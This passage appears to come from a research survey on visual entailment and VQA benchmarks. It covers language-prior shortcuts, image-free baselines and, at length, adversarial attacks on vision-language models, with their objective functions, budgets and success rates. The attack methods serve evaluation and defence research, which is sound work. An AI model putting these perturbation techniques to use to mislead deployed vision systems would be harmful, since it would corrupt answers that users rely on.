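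To demonstrate this, they wrote a program that looks only at the first few words of a question and draws an answer at random, favoring answers that were rare in training. It scored 83.25 percent on yes-or-no questions and 49.30 percent on number questions, higher than any published method in their comparison. It scored almost zero on all other questions, but its overall accuracy was still 31.81 percent, slightly above the 31.30 percent of GVQA, the model that Agrawal, Batra and colleagues had designed to resist language priors.

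Two habits had hidden the problem. VQA-CP has no official validation set, so most researchers tuned their methods on the test set. To check that a method still worked under normal conditions, they usually retrained it on VQA v2, where the answers are more evenly balanced and avoiding the common ones does less damage. Teney and colleagues instead held back 8,000 training questions and tested the same trained model on both those questions and the test set. One of their tricks, forbidding an ordinary model's top answer, raised its test accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 43 to 82 percent but lowered its overall accuracy on the held-back questions from 65 to 31 percent.

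Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, examined two methods, HINT and SCR, that train a model to rely on the parts of an image that people consider relevant. Both methods improved accuracy on VQA-CP v2 by eight to nine points over a baseline of 40.1 percent. The improvement was almost the same when the researchers replaced the relevant regions with irrelevant or random ones. HINT, for example, scored 48.2 percent with relevant regions, 48.0 with irrelevant ones and 48.1 with random ones. HINT also lowered accuracy on VQA v2 from 64.4 to 61.3 percent. The researchers concluded that the methods worked by making the model forget what it had learned about common answers.

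The two papers share three authors, so they are not fully independent, but their experiments differ and their results are consistent. The results undermine VQA-CP as a benchmark for new methods. They weaken the original finding much less, because nobody had tuned MCB or the 2015 model to the reversed answers, and both failed.

Teney and colleagues themselves want to keep the test. They recommend evaluating the same trained model on both held-back and test questions, and reporting accuracy only on questions that are neither yes-or-no nor numerical, because these are much harder to guess. In their experiments, training with mismatched images raised accuracy on such test questions from 43.95 to 45.99 percent but lowered it by about two points on the held-back ones. They interpret this as a sign of a small but real improvement. They also point out that VQA-CP varies only the link between a question's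 opening words and its answer, so a model might rely on other regularities that the test would never reveal.

### Current models without the image

All of these models are old, and most of them chose their answers from a fixed list. Researchers usually check newer, generative models by leaving out the image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) did this with Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, three of them medical and none of them VQA v2. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of the accuracy they had with the images.

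That ratio overstates how much the models learn from the text, because it includes lucky guesses. *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 26.6 percent without images and 62.1 percent with them on MMStar, a benchmark whose makers removed questions that models could solve without the image. By the measure of Asadi and colleagues, the model kept 43 percent of its accuracy without images, but random guessing would have scored 25 percent. On AI2D, a benchmark of questions about science diagrams, the same model scored 59.3 percent without images and 84.5 percent with them.

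Asadi and colleagues have stronger evidence from ReXVQA, a medical benchmark about chest X-rays. They trained a small text-only language model on its questions. On the held-out test questions, it beat all the leading vision-language models they compared, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. As with the hypothesis-only network in visual entailment, this proves that the text contains usable clues, but not that the larger models use them.

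The answer format can also be a clue. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) includes a task with five answer options in a fixed layout, on which Gemma4-31B scored 100 percent without seeing any images. On other tasks in the study, removing the images lowered models' scores by up to 60 percentage points.

Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, found hardly any successful guessing. They took 540 images and their questions from 21 public benchmarks and had a language model judge the answers. Six open-weight models answered 40 to 69 percent of the original questions correctly with the image and 5 to 9 percent without it. Singla and colleagues conclude that the questions "cannot be answered from textual priors", but their result doesn't establish this, because a model that replies that it sees no image scores zero even if it could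 have guessed. For comparison, always answering "yes" scored almost 30 percent on VQA v1, though that benchmark has a different mix of questions.

A model may return no answer when the image is missing, which makes it harder to measure how often it could answer without looking. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports an exploratory experiment in which GPT-5.5, given no image, returned an empty response to 79 percent of the questions. For 46 percent of the 4,751 questions, at least one of the five models in the experiment answered correctly. This count is generous because, with five attempts per question, some answers will be right by luck. Accuracy also depends on the instructions. Asadi and colleagues report that a model's accuracy was markedly lower when they told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they did not mention the omission.

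Current models can therefore still answer many benchmark questions from the text alone, but the share varies too much with the benchmark and the instructions to give as a single figure. A model that scores well without the image may still use the image when it has one.

*Words or Vision* (2025) tested models on VQA v2 by giving them an additional piece of text with each photograph and question. With corrupted text, the accuracy of LLaVA-NeXT-7B fell from 79.45 to 28.69 percent, and that of Qwen2-VL-7B from 85.51 to 50.79 percent. Irrelevant text had almost no effect on the first model and lowered the second's accuracy by less than two points. Both models often followed the text even when it contradicted the photograph. Additional training raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy with corrupted text to 71.25 percent.

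### How much room is left on VQA v2?

Qwen2-VL-7B scored 85.51 percent with no added text, higher than the 83.30 percent that people scored on VQA v1. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ. A model can also learn from the training data which wording most people choose, while each person answered in their own words, so the higher score does not mean that the model sees better than people do.

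Much of what remains is probably ambiguity. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, tried to extract a clean set from 600 yes-or-no questions in VQA v2. They gave the questions to several models, inspected by hand every question that any model got wrong, and discarded 352. They dropped both questions in a pair if either was ambiguous, so perhaps only half of the 352 were badly posed, which would still be more than a quarter of the sample.

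On the 248 questions that were left, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 made six errors each at best, or 2.4 percent, while the smaller GPT-4o mini made 29. The researchers checked these errors by hand and consider them real. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. So VQA v2 is close to its ceiling as a measure of ability, at least for yes-or-no questions with a clear answer. It can still measure robustness, because a model that is nearly always right on unchanged images may become much less accurate when the images are changed.

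### Compared with visual entailment

Visual entailment has three possible answers and VQA has thousands, but this difference is smaller in practice because so many VQA questions are yes-or-no. A more important difference is that VQA has no standard answer when the picture does not settle the question. Vendrow and colleagues give the example of a VQA v2 question, "Does the baby have socks on?", about a photograph in which there is no way to tell. "The baby has socks on" would be neutral in visual entailment, but in VQA people guess, and the model has to match their guesses.

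VQA keeps all ten people's answers to each question, so a researcher can see which questions divided people and set them aside. The single label in SNLI-VE doesn't show such disagreement, although it is common there too.

A wrong answer can show more about how a model misread a picture in VQA than in visual entailment. In visual entailment, a switch from entailment to contradiction means that the model now rejects something the photograph shows, and a switch to neutral means only that it no longer finds enough evidence. Neither switch shows what the model took the picture to be. In VQA, the answer "skiing" for a tennis match may show this, unless "skiing" is just the usual answer to such questions. A switch from "yes" to "no" is less informative, and it may not even lower the score if the people who answered the question disagreed.

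The pairs in VQA v2 can help separate these cases. If a model answers correctly for both photographs, it has very probably used them, and an attack on the image that changes one of those answers has disrupted something the model relied on. If it gives the same answer for both, an answer that does not change under attack is no evidence of robustness.

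## Why are these tasks used to measure vulnerability, and how is an attack scored?

Many studies of attacks on vision-language models measure success only on retrieval. In *Probing the Robustness of Vision-Language Pretrained Models*, Guan, Ding and colleagues (2024) argue that these tests do not generalize to tasks that require understanding and reasoning, because in retrieval the model only searches a collection for the best match. They tested their own attack on VQA v2, to test understanding, and on visual spatial reasoning (VSR), in which a model decides whether a statement about where objects are in a picture is true.

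The complaint doesn't apply to Zhang and colleagues, who had already attacked models on visual entailment in 2022, but it fits some later work. *A Two-Stage Globally-Diverse Adversarial Attack for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports results only for retrieval. *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Tian, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also covers visual grounding, in which a model marks the part of a picture that a phrase describes, but not entailment or VQA.

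Vulnerability seems to differ between tasks. Guan and colleagues attacked two fused models by changing only the image, by up to 8/255. VisualBERT then failed on 53 percent of the VQA questions it had answered correctly, but on only 27 percent of the VSR statements. For ViLT, the figures were 58 and 38 percent. VQA results alone are therefore a poor guide to how vulnerable a model is on other tasks.

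### The case for visual entailment and VQA

Four claims support the use of these two tasks. First, the answer should depend on both the image and the text. Second, the answer comes from a finite set, so a failure is unambiguous and standard attacks on classifiers apply. Third, in a fused model, the prediction comes from the module that combines the inputs. Fourth, a person can check the output.

Only some items require both the image and the text. A model can answer many others from language priors alone, so a correct answer after an image attack may mean that the model is robust or that it didn't use the image. A changed answer is more informative. More than half of ViLT's correct VQA answers changed although the questions stayed the same, so the image could at least influence those answers.

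Guan and colleagues also suggest that models with separate streams for image and text rely more on the text than models with a single stream. When their attack changed three words, it succeeded on 59 and 66 percent of questions for the two separate-stream models, compared with 51 and 38 percent for the two single-stream models. But when it changed only one word, single-stream VisualBERT did slightly worse than one of the separate-stream models, so the evidence for a general difference is weak.

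Because the set of answers is finite, an attack can directly try to lower the score of the correct label, instead of only pushing an embedding away from its original position. Zhang and colleagues tried both approaches on visual entailment, changing the photograph and one word of the hypothesis. The table gives their attack success rates in percent.

| What the attack tries to change | ALBEF | TCL |
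|---|---|---|
| The separate image and text embeddings | 39.53 | 36.60 |
| The joint embedding | 52.72 | 49.92 |
| The scores of the three labels | 70.57 | 66.46 |

Targeting the labels made the attack much stronger, so an entailment result based only on embeddings would have made both models look more robust than they are.

A finite set of answers may not make every failure unambiguous. In VQA, a model that switches from "white" to "off-white" may lose little or no credit, since people gave both answers. In visual entailment, a switch away from a mistaken label can be a correction. The size of the set also matters. Random guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, a third of the entailment pairs, and almost nothing when there are 3,129 answers to choose from. Under attack, ViLT got 28.3 percent of yes-or-no questions right but only 1.3 percent of questions about color. Success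 rates from visual entailment and VQA are therefore not directly comparable.

Generative models lose much of this advantage because they can write anything. *Chain of Attack* (2025), a paper on transfer attacks, points out that researchers use different rules to compute success rates for generated responses.

The table also supports the claim about fused models. For visual entailment, attacking the joint embedding worked better than attacking the separate ones, as expected if the label comes from the joint embedding. For retrieval, where these models also use the separate embeddings, the choice made almost no difference: the success rates for ALBEF retrieving captions on Flickr30K were 65.70 and 66.40 percent. Visual entailment therefore tests the combined representation more directly than retrieval does. However, we still can't tell from a wrong label where the error arose, because the altered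 photograph passes through the image encoder first.

A person can check one photograph against one sentence in seconds. A ranking of the 25,000 captions in the usual MSCOCO test is much harder to judge, because several captions may suit the same picture. But people often disagree about neutral pairs, so human checking works best on pairs with a clear answer.

### Three ways to count the same failures

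Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 items right before an attack and 27 right afterwards, and that no wrong answer becomes right. Its accuracy under attack is 27 percent, a drop of 63 percentage points. The attack has made 63 of the 90 originally correct answers wrong, which is 70 percent. Papers have used "attack success rate" for both the 63-point drop and the 70 percent figure.

In general, let N be the number of items, C the number the model gets right before the attack, B the number it gets right both before and after, and G the number it gets right only after. Then

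accuracy under attack = (B + G) / N,

drop in accuracy = (C − B − G) / N,

share of correct answers lost = (C − B) / C.

G is often small but need not be zero. An attack that pushes an embedding away from its original position does not use the correct label, so it can change a wrong answer to the right one. The next table shows how the scores differ.

| Invented case | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Drop | Correct answers lost |
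|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 right, then 27 | 90% | 27% | 63 points | 70% |
| The same, but 5 wrong answers become right | 90% | 32% | 58 points | 70% |
| A weaker model: 63 right, then none | 63% | 0% | 63 points | 100% |

The first and last models have the same drop in accuracy, but the last model's accuracy fell to zero. A model can't lose more accuracy than it started with, so measuring the drop makes weak models look robust. Measuring the share of correct answers lost corrects for this, but it hides how accurate the model was before the attack. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model that might be attacked mainly needs to know its accuracy under attack.

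The difference also matters in real results. Guan and colleagues report that VisualBERT's accuracy on VQA fell by 54.16 points to 16.64 percent, so it started at 70.80 percent. Dividing the drop by the starting accuracy gives 76.5 percent, in line with their reported success rate of 76.49 percent.

### Which definition did the studies use?

Guan and colleagues define the success rate as the share of originally correct predictions that the attack makes wrong, and they also report accuracy under attack. Their definition does not specify how to treat a VQA answer that earns only partial credit.

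Zhang and colleagues report an "attack success rate" but give no formula for it. Their retrieval results suggest that they mean the drop in percentage points. Their attack, Co-Attack, replaces a word and then computes an image change that works together with the new word. When CLIP searched MSCOCO for pictures, Co-Attack's success rate was 32.31 percent for the top result and 64.67 percent for the top ten. If these were shares of correct matches lost, the second would normally be lower, because it is harder to push the right picture out of the top ten than out of first place.

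In *On Success and Simplicity*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) repeated Co-Attack with the same budgets and defined the retrieval score as the share of originally correct matches lost. They report 98.22 percent for the top result and 94.32 percent for the top ten. The two studies agree if CLIP originally ranked the right picture first for about a third of the captions, because the other study's drop of 32.31 points would then be nearly the largest possible.

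It is unclear from the paper whether the entailment figures are also drops in percentage points. The highest is 79.27, for Co-Attack on ALBEF. If that is a drop in points, and ALBEF started at, say, 90 percent accuracy, it would have lost 88 percent of its correct answers.

For visual entailment, Ren and colleagues count an attack as successful if the predicted relationship changes. As worded, this includes pairs the model initially got wrong, even if the new label is correct. *One Perturbation is Enough* (2025), which computes a single image change and a single word to use on every input, reports plain accuracy on SNLI-VE and describes an average decrease of nearly 20 percent. This could mean percentage points or a share of the original accuracy, so a model that starts at 80 percent could fall to about 60 or 64 percent. The paper presents these results for reference only because the dataset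 contains labeling errors.

Tian and colleagues define success differently. In their main retrieval experiments, an attack succeeds if the altered image appears among the top results for a caption chosen in advance, or if that caption appears among the top results for the image. They also report the benefit of a defense as a relative reduction in the attack success rate. In one of their grounding tests, the rate fell from 6.70 to 1.36 percent, which is a reduction of about 80 percent by their formula but only about five percentage points.

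| Study | Tasks | What counts as success | Image budget | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Entailment, grounding, retrieval | No formula; retrieval figures fit a drop in points | 2/255 | 1 |
| Guan and colleagues | VQA, VSR | A correct answer becomes wrong | Up to 8/255; 14/255 for one model | Up to 3 |
| Tian and colleagues | Grounding, retrieval | The model gives the attacker's chosen result, or performance drops | 2/255 and 4/255 | None |
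| Chen and colleagues | Retrieval | Based on the top-ranked result | 8/255 | 1 |
| Ren and colleagues | Mainly retrieval; also entailment and grounding | For entailment, the predicted label changes | 2/255 | 1 |

### Choices that move the number

Zhang and colleagues tested only pairs labeled entailment and discarded the neutral and contradiction pairs, explaining that they were concerned with the attack's performance. This choice avoids most of the known label errors, but it limits the experiment to measuring whether an attack can make a model reject a true description. The experiment doesn't test whether an attack can make a model accept a description the picture does not support, such as that a photograph of an empty street shows a crowd. That failure is probably more dangerous for anyone who uses a model to check whether a picture supports a claim.

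False support may also be harder to produce. An attack on an entailment pair succeeds if the model switches to either of the other labels, so it only has to destroy the match between picture and sentence. To create false support, an attack has to produce a match that was not there. Retrieval offers an indirect comparison. Using PGD with a budget of 2/255, Tian and colleagues got ALBEF to return a result chosen in advance in fewer than 4 percent of cases. Ren and colleagues used the same method and budget but needed only to displace the correct match, and they succeeded in 57 to 62 percent. The experiments probably differ in other ways too. A stronger attack by Tian and colleagues reached 59 to 66 percent, so a low rate for a chosen result can also reflect a weak search.

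Keeping only entailment pairs can also make a biased model look more accurate and robust than it is. A model that always answers "entailment" would score 100 percent before and after any attack. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 Vision had a strong tendency to answer "entailment" and came close to behaving this way.

Many studies use only part of the test data because computing attacks takes time. Guan and colleagues used 5,000 of the roughly 214,000 validation questions in VQA v2, and Ren and colleagues used 2,000 of the 17,901 test pairs in SNLI-VE. A success rate of one third measured on 2,000 pairs has a margin of error of about two percentage points. When Ren and colleagues computed changes on CLIP and tested them on ALBEF, three older methods scored between 32.70 and 33.17 percent, too close to rank. Their own method scored 38.97 percent, and chance is unlikely to explain that difference.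 How researchers choose the subset may matter more than its size, because the mix of labels or question types can change the result considerably.

The budget has a large effect on an attack's success rate, and image budgets have not followed a steady trend. Zhang and colleagues used 2/255 in 2022, and Guan and colleagues used up to 14/255 for one model in 2024. In 2026, Chen and colleagues used 8/255, while Ren and colleagues used 2/255 in their main experiments. Both 2026 papers tested the method from *Set-level Guidance Attack* by computing the changes on ALBEF and trying them on TCL in a search for Flickr30K captions. The success rate was 45.84 percent at 2/255 and 89.67 percent at 8/255. The main difference between the two tests was the size of the permitted change, so the higher rate does not show that TCL had become more vulnerable or that the attack had improved.

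In one experiment, Ren and colleagues tested their own method on the same pair of models with different budgets. When the attack changed one word, the success rate rose from 46 percent at an image budget of 1/255 to 64 percent at 2/255, 83 percent at 8/255 and 91 percent at 16/255. With the image budget fixed at 2/255, the success rate rose from 64 percent with one word changed to 98 percent with five.

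The number of search steps also affects the measured success rate. Guan and colleagues ran 40 steps, while Zhang and colleagues ran 10. In a test on VSR, the success rate of Guan and colleagues' attack rose significantly between 5 and 40 steps, so a short search can make a model look more robust at the same budget.

### When a changed word changes the answer

Replacing one word can change the correct answer, as with "guitar" and "piano". In VQA, too, if an attack turns "What color is the plate?" into "What color is the cup?", the old answer no longer applies. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that earlier attacks limited the number of replaced words but not their meaning.

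In visual entailment, *One Perturbation is Enough* judges the model's answers against the original labels and presents every mismatch as a success, even though its attack can change what a hypothesis means. The attack put the word "getting" into many different hypotheses. "A street vendor is selling toys" became "A street vendor is getting toys", and "A superhero is riding a horse" became "A superhero is getting a horse". A photograph of a man selling toys does not show that he is getting any, so neutral would be a reasonable answer.

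Testing only entailment pairs makes the problem worse. If a photograph supports a sentence, replacing an important word with one that means something else will usually make the sentence no longer match the photograph. The correct answer is then no longer entailment, but the study counts a model's change to that answer as a failure.

Most of the evidence that altered sentences keep their meaning comes from automatic scores. *One Perturbation is Enough* reports BERTScores of about 0.87 to 0.89 between original and altered sentences, slightly higher than for Co-Attack. These scores are weak evidence because BERTScore compares texts word by word, so a sentence with one changed word matches the original almost everywhere, even if that word reverses the sentence's meaning. High scores are also easy to get, as Llama's explanations for black images showed.

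Guan and colleagues had five undergraduates, all native English speakers, rate 1,000 pairs of original and altered questions for meaning and grammar on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack could replace up to three words, but the researchers filtered out antonyms and required a minimum similarity between the two questions. The table shows the average ratings for the questions altered to mislead each model, with an automatic similarity score for comparison.

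| Model under attack | Meaning, rated by people | Grammar, rated by people | Automatic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| ViLT | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| VLE | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| VisualBERT | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The human ratings do not support the researchers' conclusion that the altered questions are largely indistinguishable from the originals. Averages between 0.42 and 0.60 suggest that many questions lost at least part of their meaning, and the grammar ratings are no better. The automatic similarity score does not match the human ratings either, since the questions for LXMERT have the highest similarity and the lowest rating for meaning. The study is small, and an average does not show how many questions had a new correct answer. But the ratings are consistent with the crowdworkers' judgments of BERT-Attack that Hauser and colleagues collected.

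Better candidate words may help somewhat to preserve meaning. Chen and colleagues add synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning, to the words that BERT suggests. But their attack then picks the candidate that does the most damage, which may well change the meaning.

This problem can dominate a result when an attack changes both image and text. Ren and colleagues computed changes on ALBEF and tested them on CLIP, which had to find the right Flickr30K caption for each image. Changing only the image removed 8.34 percent of the correct top matches, changing only a word removed 29.20 percent, and Co-Attack, which changes both, removed 29.57 percent. Nearly all of the combined result came from the word change, whose validity is in doubt. In white-box tests on ALBEF, the image change had the larger effect, removing 57.04 percent on its own, compared with 11.57 percent for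 the word change.

### What a paper needs to report

For visual entailment, the most useful result would be a table for each correct label showing how many pairs changed from each answer to each of the others under attack. Readers could then compute all three scores and see whether the attack made the model wrongly answer "entailment" or only made it miss true entailments. For VQA, a paper should report accuracy with and without the attack on the same questions, the share of correct answers lost, and the rule for partial credit.

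A number from one paper is comparable with a number from another only if both also state

- which items they used, how they chose them, and the mix of labels or question types;
- the image budget, the number of search steps, and the number of words the attack could replace;
- whether any wrong answer counted as a success or only a chosen one;
- whether the researchers computed the attack on the model under test or on a surrogate, and which surrogate;
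- separate results for changing the image, the text, and both.

If an attack changes words, people who haven't seen the model's output also need to answer the altered questions or label the altered pairs. Only items whose correct answer stays the same should count toward the success rate. Without this check, the image-only result is safer to compare.

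## What have attacks on visual entailment and VQA found?

*Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2017) found that neither attention nor a modular design gave VQA models much protection against altered images. Attention gives more weight to the parts of an image that matter for the question. The attacks targeted two models that use it, MCB, which uses the same network for every question, and N2NMN, which assembles a network for each question. The attackers had full access to the models and changed only the image. At the time, it was unclear whether attacks that mislead image classifiers would also work on VQA models, many of which used attention. Other researchers had found that altered images that misled classifiers did not mislead object detectors, which also have to locate things.

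### Forcing a chosen answer

Xu and colleagues chose the wrong answer in advance, which is harder than causing just any mistake. They searched for the altered image that minimizes

−log p(target) + [τ + log p(current)] + 10 · max(0, d − 18).

Here p(target) is the probability the model gives to the chosen answer, and p(current) is the probability of the answer it gives at that point in the search. The part in brackets applies only while the two answers differ, and the constant τ keeps it from becoming negative. The size of the change, d, is the root-mean-square difference per pixel value on the scale from 0 to 255. The last term is zero for small changes and grows quickly above 18, which keeps d under a limit of 20. That limit is generous compared with a budget of 2/255, under which d cannot exceed 2, but the average change was below 10.

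The cleanest test used 100 hand-picked cases in which both models had answered the question correctly before the attack. The target was a plausible but wrong answer, and the attack made both models give it in every case.

A larger test combined 6,000 question-answer pairs with five photographs and had a success rate of 94 to 96 percent. This figure is harder to interpret because the researchers chose questions and photographs independently, and half of the pairs joined a frequent question with one of its three most common answers. The models may have given some of those answers without any attack.

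Whether an attack succeeded depended more on the target answer than on the photograph. In another test, the researchers tried ten question-answer pairs on 5,000 photographs each. For each model, the attack succeeded on every photograph with nine of the pairs and on none with the tenth. The pair that failed on N2NMN was "Who manufactured this plane?" with the target "japan", and a different pair failed on MCB.

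When the target answer did not fit the question, such as a number for a question about color, the attack's success rate dropped to 7.8 percent for MCB and 4.6 percent for N2NMN. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the language prior. The models had learned which answers suit which questions, and the altered images rarely overcame that.

The low rates leave out attacks that produced a wrong answer other than the target. In one example, the researchers tried to make MCB answer "partly" to "What animal is next to the man?". The model's top answer was instead "yes", with a probability of only 4.2 percent. Most later studies would have counted this attack as a success because they count any wrong answer.

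### When two changes cancel out

Zhang and colleagues altered both the image and the text when they attacked ALBEF and TCL on the entailment pairs in SNLI-VE's test set. They limited image changes to 2/255 and text changes to one word. In the guitar example, altering only the photograph caused ALBEF to make a wrong prediction, but replacing a word as well restored the original prediction.

To see how this can happen, suppose that the image change shifts the joint embedding by a vector a, and the word change shifts it by b. If the effects simply add up, the length of the total shift follows from

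|a + b|² = |a|² + |b|² + 2|a||b| cos β,

where β is the angle between the two shifts. Two shifts of length 1 add up to 1.73 at an angle of 60 degrees, but only to 1 at 120 degrees and 0.52 at 150 degrees. Zhang and colleagues measured these angles on SNLI-VE. When they computed the two changes separately, the angles ranged from 0 to 180 degrees, so many of the changes worked against each other.

Their method, Co-Attack, chooses the word first, because text does not allow small numerical steps. It then searches for an image change that suits the new sentence. Write i and t for the original image and text, i′ and t′ for the altered ones, m for the joint embedding of a pair, and D for a measure of the difference between two embeddings. The search maximizes

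D(m(i′, t′), m(i, t′)) + 3 · D(m(i′, t′), m(i, t)).

The first term measures the effect of the image change once the new word is in place. The second measures how far the altered pair has moved from the original pair, so an image change that undoes the effect of the new word scores badly. With this method, most of the angles were below 90 degrees. The method used a weight of 3, but any weight from 1 to 5 gave similar results. For their final comparison on entailment, the researchers attacked the scores of the three labels instead of the embedding.

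The table shows success rates in percent. The source table for the embedding results has headings that are hard to match to its columns, so the first three rows are based on the assumption that it lists the settings in the same order as the paper's retrieval results.

| Target of the attack | What changes | ALBEF | TCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint embedding | One word | 33.17 | 37.23 |
| Joint embedding | Image | 42.28 | 32.91 |
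| Joint embedding | Both, computed separately | 52.72 | 49.92 |
| Label scores | Image | 77.30 | 72.47 |
| Label scores | Both, computed separately | 70.57 | 66.46 |
| Label scores | Both, with Co-Attack | 79.27 | 76.43 |

Co-Attack beat the uncoordinated attack by 9 to 10 percentage points, but changing only the image also beat the uncoordinated attack, by 6 to 7 points. The image-only result is the clearest evidence in the study that separate changes to the image and text can cancel out. It also conflicts with the researchers' general conclusion that changing both inputs is stronger than changing one. For entailment, that conclusion holds only when the attack targets an embedding.

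Co-Attack gained only 2 points over the image-only attack on ALBEF and 4 on TCL, and some of that gain may come from word changes that altered the correct label. The image-only attack alone, with a change of at most 2/255, made both models reject most of the true descriptions in the test.

The quality of the search also matters. Zhang and colleagues adapted Xu and colleagues' image attack as a baseline, and it reached 58.21 percent on ALBEF, compared with 77.30 percent for PGD. The baseline may have stopped too early, because Zhang and colleagues report using 10 search steps in their experiments, whereas the original attack allowed up to 1,000.

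Whether an attack targets the separate or joint embeddings matters much less in retrieval than in entailment. When ALBEF retrieved images from Flickr30K, the attack success rates were 63.76 and 62.92 percent. When it retrieved captions from MSCOCO, attacking the separate embeddings even worked better, at 65.02 percent against 60.54 percent.

Coordination also helps less reliably in retrieval. On ALBEF, Co-Attack raised the success rate for Flickr30K captions from 65.70 to 70.60 percent but lowered it for MSCOCO captions from 60.54 to 58.84 percent. When Ren and colleagues repeated the Flickr30K comparison in 2026, separate and coordinated changes had almost the same success rates on ALBEF, 69.45 and 69.86 percent. On TCL, coordination added about 2 percentage points. The large benefit on entailment may therefore not carry over to other tasks.

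### From a public model to its fine-tuned versions

All these attacks use the gradients of the model under test. But a company may fine-tune a public model on private data and not release the result. *VLATTACK* (Yin, Ye and colleagues, 2023) examined whether access to the public model is enough to attack the fine-tuned one. The method computes image changes on the public model but also submits inputs to the fine-tuned model to see whether its answer has changed, so it is neither a white-box attack nor a pure transfer attack.

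VLATTACK has three stages and stops as soon as one succeeds:

1. It changes the image so that the features inside the public model differ as much as possible from the original ones, in every block of both the image encoder and the part that combines image and text.
2. If the answer stays the same, it restores the original image and tries replacing single words.
3. If that also fails, it combines the altered image with the most promising sentences, adjusting the image further for each one.

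The image budget was 16/255, eight times that of Zhang and colleagues. For each task, the researchers used 5,000 items that the models had answered correctly. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | Task | Image only | Word only | All three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | VQA | 65.20 | 17.24 | 78.05 |
| BLIP | VQA | 25.04 | 21.04 | 48.78 |
| UniTAB | VQA | 48.40 | 14.20 | 62.20 |
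| OFA | VQA | 54.05 | 10.22 | 78.82 |
| OFA | Entailment | 29.19 | 10.51 | 41.78 |

OFA and UniTAB write their answers one token at a time, whereas ViLT chooses from a list. Writing answers this way did not protect OFA, which failed about as often as ViLT on VQA.

The last column is higher than the others partly because its attack gets several attempts and stops at the first success. Such an attack cannot do worse than its first stage, apart from differences in the number of image steps. The column measures how easily someone who can query the model repeatedly will find a failure, not how often a single altered pair causes one.

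OFA was much harder to mislead on entailment than on VQA. One likely reason is that the entailment test used pairs with a mix of labels. Yin and colleagues do not mention restricting it to entailment pairs, which are probably the easiest to attack. The study also scores VQA more strictly. It accepts only the answer that most people gave, so a change from "white" to "off-white" counts as a successful attack.

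The researchers' human study suggests that this rule matters a lot. Crowdworkers looked at 650 original photographs and questions with the answers ViLT gave after the attack. By majority vote, they judged 287 answers (44 percent) definitely wrong and 307 (47 percent) definitely correct. If the attack had succeeded on 78 percent of this sample, as it did overall, only about 143 answers would have stayed the same. At least 164 of the roughly 507 "successful" attacks, about a third, would then have left ViLT with an answer that people judged correct.

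Careless judging could explain some of this gap, but the same pattern appears for SSP, an older image-only attack. Its success rate was 50 percent, but people considered 28 percent of the answers definitely wrong. Yin and colleagues present the human study as support for their method because VLATTACK still outperformed SSP. The study does support that ranking, but it also suggests that the success rates overstate how often the model was actually wrong.

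### An attack without queries

In *VQAttack* (Yin, Ye and colleagues, 2024), several of the same researchers removed the queries, computing the changes entirely on a public model and then testing them on fine-tuned VQA models. A public model may never have learned to answer questions, so it has no answer score to attack, but many such models have learned to fill in missing words. The researchers therefore had ChatGPT merge each question and its correct answer into a statement, such as "The plate is white", and hid the answer. They then changed the image to make the hidden word harder for the public model to recover and to push the model's internal features away from their original values. The attack also periodically replaced words in the question with similar ones.

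The VQA v2 test used 6,000 questions that all five target models had answered correctly. The scoring was stricter than in VLATTACK, since an attack succeeded only if the new answer was not among the correct ones. The success rate was 62 to 79 percent when the target was a fine-tuned version of the public model, and 13 to 61 percent between different models. The highest rates between different models were for ALBEF and TCL, which share much of their design. Keeping the fine-tuned parameters private therefore gives little protection if an attacker can obtain the model they came from.

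### Does text matter more than the image?

In 2024, Guan and colleagues returned to attacks with full access to the model, targeting ViLT, VisualBERT, LXMERT and VLE on VQA. Their method estimates how much each image region and each word supports the answer by multiplying each attention layer's scores by their gradients, keeping the positive values, and combining the results across layers. It then weakens the important regions and replaces the important words first.

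One of their main conclusions is that text strongly influences how these models combine their inputs. The results for attacks on a single input only partly support this. The table shows success rates in percent on VQA, with an image budget of 8/255 (14/255 for VLE).

| Model | Image only | One word | Three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 57.98 | 18.69 | 50.95 |
| VisualBERT | 53.42 | 28.41 | 37.68 |
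| LXMERT | 55.50 | 33.93 | 59.45 |
| VLE | 68.06 | 26.54 | 66.49 |

Changing the image worked better than changing three words on three of the four models, and better than changing one word on all of them. When VLATTACK changed only one input, changing the image also worked better than changing the text for every model on both VQA and entailment. But in Zhang and colleagues' results for TCL, changing one word did slightly more damage than changing the image when the attack targeted the joint embedding.

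Such comparisons probably cannot settle the issue, because there is no common scale for changing pixel values by 8/255 and changing three words. VQA questions average about six words, so three words are roughly half the question, and the human ratings suggest that many of the altered questions no longer meant the same thing. These experiments show that the text influences the answer, but not that it matters more than the image.

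The case for text looks stronger on VSR, the spatial reasoning task, where Guan and colleagues found that changing three words succeeded more often than changing the image on two of three models. On LXMERT, changing the words succeeded 59.73 percent of the time and changing the image 37.20 percent. But the search for image changes was probably weak on this task. When they added a term to the image part of the attack, the success rate for changing both inputs rose from 59.30 to 91.90 percent on ViLT, and from 53.97 to 91.20 percent on LXMERT.

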